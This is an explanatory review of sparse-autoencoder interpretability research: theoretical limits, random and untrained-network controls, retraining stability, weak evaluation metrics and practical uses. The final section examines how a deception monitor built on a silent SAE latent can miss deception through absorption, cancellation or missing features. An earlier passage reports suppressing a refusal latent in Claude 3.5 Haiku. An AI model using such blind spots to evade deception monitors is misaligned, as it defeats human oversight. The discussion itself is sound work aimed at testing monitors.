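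The theorem behind this solution sets no upper limit on the number of latents, but it needs one when the latents use ReLU. With four latents, the two axes of the plane and their opposites reconstruct every input exactly, including the one above, so their loss is lower than that of the true directions.

The recovery theorem of Cui and colleagues, described earlier, requires extremely rare features, no positive overlaps between their directions, and at least as many latents as features. They also prove that the true directions are the only solution if the number of latents equals the number of features. At most 2d directions without positive overlaps fit in d dimensions, so this uniqueness result covers at most two latents per input dimension, or 1,024 latents for 512 inputs. Typical SAEs have 16 to 64 latents per input dimension.

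Other guarantees require different conditions. The proof by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, allows several features to be active at once but depends on the latents' starting weights. Shi and colleagues also cite a method by Liu (2026) that finds the directions inside a function when the researcher can choose its inputs and observe noisy outputs, whereas an SAE is usually trained only on a fixed sample of recorded activations.

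A sparsity penalty excludes many wrong solutions but favors others, including those with absorption. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so two features generate all the data. For penalty weights up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents has a lower total of error and penalty than the best dictionary with two. The data contain no distinctions finer than the two clusters, though an observer might interpret the 1,000 latents as evidence of them.

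Rare features are especially hard to recover. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four SAE designs on 3,200 artificial features with widely different frequencies. Although all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

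### From directions to an explanation

Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ greatly from how much the direction affects the model's behaviour. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a language model's vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part, a combination of a few directions that influence which words the model produces, held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping this part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the remainder was swapped. An SAE could therefore reconstruct more than 90 percent of the variance in these vectors and still lose the part that mattered most for the answer.

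Explanations built from latents also have gaps. In another study that Shi and colleagues review, Marks and colleagues (2025) traced the circuit that the small language model Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of this behaviour, whereas accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the circuit also included the SAE's reconstruction errors, and removing those from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

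Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in an 18-layer model after replacing its MLP blocks with a system of 10 million latents. According to Shi and colleagues, about 39 percent of the weighted influence from input to output passed through error terms. These terms make the replacement match the original exactly on a given prompt, so the match is not evidence that the latents explain the computation.

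### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much an SAE's usual scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained three restricted versions on the same 500 million tokens. One version kept random decoder columns, and another kept random encoder weights. A third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder column move but held its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. All the other weights could learn. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents:

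| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can predict a concept, such as a review's sentiment, from a few latents. Guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing tests whether exchanging latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

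They also measured automated interpretability. One language model described each latent from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

No single restricted version comes close to the fully trained SAEs on every test, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it says that the restricted versions match them. The summary compares the trained SAE with the frozen-decoder version on probing and with the soft-frozen version on editing. Across the models and layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

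The soft-frozen directions are also only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component of length 0.6, about 29 times the typical overlap between two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But this learned component does not explain the whole result. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a learned component of at most 0.31, the probing score fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681.

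The experiment therefore makes these scores weaker evidence for the third claim, identification. Some tests do separate learned directions from random ones. Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of changing the names in a sentence, and Shi and colleagues report that an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

Human readers can be misled too. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates or random directions in the language model BERT. According to Shi and colleagues, the readers found patterns in 80 percent of the sets for coordinates and 82 percent of the sets for random directions, but in only 14 percent of random sets of sentences. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions when the sentences came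 from three different collections.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

A second control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions with random weights. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

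The SAEs for the random networks often had interpretability scores and reconstruction errors similar to those of the SAEs for the trained networks. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrower in the largest. The interpretability score fell almost to chance when every token was given fresh noise.

The fresh-noise result suggests that a random network still passes on information about which tokens it received, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word "short" and a language model can describe it correctly. But that latent reflects the text, not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few.

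Tasks with known answers separate trained and random networks more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) in which latents from a trained model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, and latents from a random one scored 0.01. Even these scores could be misleading, because latents from the first layer scored 0.52 when the count included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it did not.

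### Retraining with a new seed or a different width

If SAEs recover the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose (2025) and pairs latents from different runs if the cosine similarity of their decoder columns exceeds 0.7. A stricter count also requires their encoder weights to match.

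A threshold of 0.7 is low. Suppose two runs learn different pairs of perpendicular axes in the same plane. Even if one pair is rotated 45 degrees from the other, each axis has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with an axis from the other run, so every latent counts as reproduced. But a direction that represents one feature in the first run would then be an equal mixture of two in the second.

Whether separately trained SAEs learn the same features depends on the SAE. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, and 94 percent of the latents in the first had a match of at least 0.7 in the second. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output learned different features with each seed, while those trained to reconstruct activations learned stable features across seeds. Shi and colleagues report both results.

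Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared stable and unstable latents across many seeds, models and SAE designs. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but they lay in subspaces that recurred from run to run. In artificial data, the SAEs recovered a known subspace each time but learned different latents within it, as in the example of the rotated axes. A description of an unstable latent may therefore no longer apply after retraining, even though the subspace is real.

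Changing the width raises a similar problem. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues used the method that split the "Einstein" latent, training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder columns of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of them active per column, and explained 55 percent of the variance in the columns. Many latents that look basic at one width can therefore be partly broken down into others. Because the test did not involve the model's behaviour, these may be real components of a concept or only a convenient way to compress the columns.

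### Testing the interpretability metrics

With a reliable score for polysemanticity, researchers could compare SAEs without a list of true features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* tests nine candidate scores. According to the theorem described earlier, loosening the limits on rate and error never raises the lowest polysemanticity an SAE can achieve. Mencattini and colleagues reason that a valid metric should show the same trend in trained SAEs.

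The first measure, V, uses pairs of SAEs in which one has a lower rate or error than the other and is no higher in either. V is the fraction of these pairs in which the metric rates that SAE as less polysemantic, contrary to the expected trend. Guessing would give V = 0.5. The second measure, ρ, is a rank correlation. A metric that followed the trend perfectly would have V = 0 and ρ = 1.

They applied both to published scores from SAEBench, a public benchmark. Their introduction mentions SAEs for GPT-2 as well as Gemma, but all the results they report are for Gemma:

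| Metric | V, TopK | V, ReLU | ρ, TopK | ρ, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| Isolation | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.39 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.13 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.61 | 0.86 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Disentanglement | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.00 | −0.49 |
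| Unlearning | 0.76 | 0.79 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.89 | 0.99 | −0.68 | −0.63 |

No metric clearly passed. Sparse probing and splitting did best on TopK SAEs, but their correlations were weak and became negative on ReLU SAEs.

The test is flawed because the theorem is about the best possible SAE under each pair of limits, while the test compares individual trained SAEs. A well-trained SAE can have a lower rate, a lower error and less polysemanticity than a badly trained one, and the test would count this as a violation even if the metric were perfect.

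Width could explain the poor result for automated interpretability. Shi and colleagues report that wider SAEs in SAEBench had lower error and better interpretability scores in every design. Under the test, a wide SAE should look at least as polysemantic as a narrow one with the same rate, because its error is lower. But the narrow one may actually contain more mixtures because of hedging. The table is therefore better evidence that the metrics disagree with the theory than that any of the metrics is wrong.

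An audit by Chanin (2026) gives firmer evidence because it includes artificial data with known features. As Shi and colleagues describe, Chanin built an ideal dictionary from 4,096 true feature directions with exactly correct activities. On spurious correlation removal, this dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Some scores were also very noisy, with repeated evaluations of the same SAE varying by 23 percent on one version of targeted probe perturbation, compared with 0.2 percent on the steadiest probing scores.

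*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) introduces another score, which needs neither labelled concepts nor a separate embedding model, but it was not among the nine in the test. Any such score needs a cutoff to label a latent monosemantic. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the coherence of latents in Gemma 2 9B in three ways and found continuous distributions with no natural gap between coherent and incoherent latents.

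### Where latents have been useful

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these results. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against them. A latent can help someone find or change something in a network even if its direction doesn't exactly match a feature's, and several recent cases support this.

The best-controlled case comes from Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's activations, using examples in which gender perfectly predicted profession. An annotator then read the latents that influenced the classifier and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. In Pythia-70M, switching off 55 of the 67 latents raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 24.4 to 76.0 percent, while switching off 55 random latents had no effect. Shi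 and colleagues caution that the experiment covers one task, that the annotator knew what to look for, and that nobody compared the method with a direction trained to detect gender.

Shi and colleagues also report a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy dropped to 48.1 percent when researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing a single latent associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93 percent, which is good evidence that the latent affects behaviour on those questions. The researchers did not measure broader side effects.

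A latent may be better for detecting a concept than for controlling it. Cassano and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs used to remove unwanted concepts from generated images. Multiplying the relevant latents by a negative number damaged 43 to 61 percent of the images. When they used the latents only to find the affected parts of an image and replaced those parts, damage under one of the methods fell from 57 to 16.3 percent, according to Shi and colleagues.

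Trained classifiers are usually better than SAE latents at detecting concepts named in advance. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, and several supervised methods detected them better than SAE latents did. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, even with few examples or wrong labels. As Shi and colleagues point out, such comparisons do not measure how well SAEs suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for, which may be their main advantage.

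### What to check before giving a latent a meaning

If the 20 passages that activate a latent most all contain threats, the latent may seem to mean "threat", but a researcher should first examine its weaker activations. For every 100,000 tokens, the latent might respond once to a threat at strength 10 and 100 times to legal warnings at strength 1. The strongest examples would all be threats, yet legal warnings would account for 91 percent of the latent's total activity. Sampling passages from every part of the activation range would reveal this.

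The researcher should also look at latents with similar decoder columns. The SAE's output along a direction v of length 1 is

v·x̂ = v·c + Σᵢ hᵢ (v·vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the decoder column of latent i and c is the decoder's bias. If the threat latent is silent but five others are active at strength 2, each overlapping it by 0.2, they add 2 units along its direction. Some of this may be harmless interference, or the other latents may represent kinds of threat that the first one misses.

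Features that usually occur together need separate tests. If 95 percent of the threats in a dataset contain swearing, a latent that detects only swearing will respond to 95 percent of the threats. Testing the latent on polite threats and friendly swearing would show which feature it detects. These tests also help identify hedging and mixed latents, where the latent combines both features.

Researchers should then run the same procedure on three baselines, which are random directions, an SAE with a frozen decoder and an SAE for an untrained network. If the description of the threat latent predicts activations with 90 percent accuracy and descriptions from a baseline reach 88 percent, the 90 percent score adds little support for the claim.

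An intervention can test whether the model uses the latent. The researcher should predict the effect beforehand, try several strengths, compare the result with a random change of the same size, and measure what else changes. Large changes can push the model into states it never normally reaches. In the image study, between 45 and 100 percent of the changed activations fell outside the normal range of sizes at typical settings.

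A good description of a latent does not make the effect of intervening on it easy to predict. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, a language model ranked three to five latents with similar top examples by how likely each was to steer a given prompt. The correct latent's average rank was 0.457, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average improved to 0.381 with information about which later latents each one influenced, and to 0.355 with all the information combined.

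### When a safety claim depends on a silent latent

Claims based on an inactive latent are harder to justify than claims based on an active one, because a latent can be inactive for many reasons while its feature is present. The feature may be too weak to cross the threshold, or a more specific latent may have absorbed it. The feature may also have no latent, which is most likely for rare features. A monitor could therefore be wrong to treat a model as honest because its latent for deception is inactive.

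Another feature can also cancel it, as in the earlier example of two opposite features from Cui and colleagues. A latent can fail to respond to a feature even when its decoder column nearly matches the feature's direction. Bal examined 22 artificial features whose directions matched decoder columns with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, the latents for two of these features never responded when the feature was present. Shi and colleagues report that the number was as high as 17 in a deliberately degraded SAE.

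The more often a latent misses a concept, the weaker the evidence its inactivity provides that the concept is absent. Suppose 1 percent of conversations contain deception, and the latent activates in 60 percent of those and in no others. An inactive latent then lowers the probability of deception from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent. If misses were independent, ten inactive readings would lower it to about one in a million. But absorption makes a latent miss the same kinds of input every time, so ten readings from similar conversations may provide almost no more evidence than one.

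A monitor that uses an autoencoder's units to detect deception needs to be tested for how often it misses deception, on varied examples where deception is known to be present, including examples from models that researchers have trained to deceive. A classifier trained on the full activations would be a useful comparison. In the chess study, linear classifiers scored 0.98 at detecting properties of the board, while the best SAE latents scored 0.48. A linear classifier can also miss features that only a nonlinear decoder can read.

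Researchers can also test the latent in the conversations where it is inactive by adding the estimated direction for deception to the activations at increasing strengths and recording when the latent starts to activate. If it activates only above strength 3, its inactivity is no evidence against deception at strength 2. If it never activates, its inactivity in those conversations is no evidence against deception at all. The test's reliability depends on the estimated direction, which should come from labelled examples of deception and not from the latent's own decoder column.
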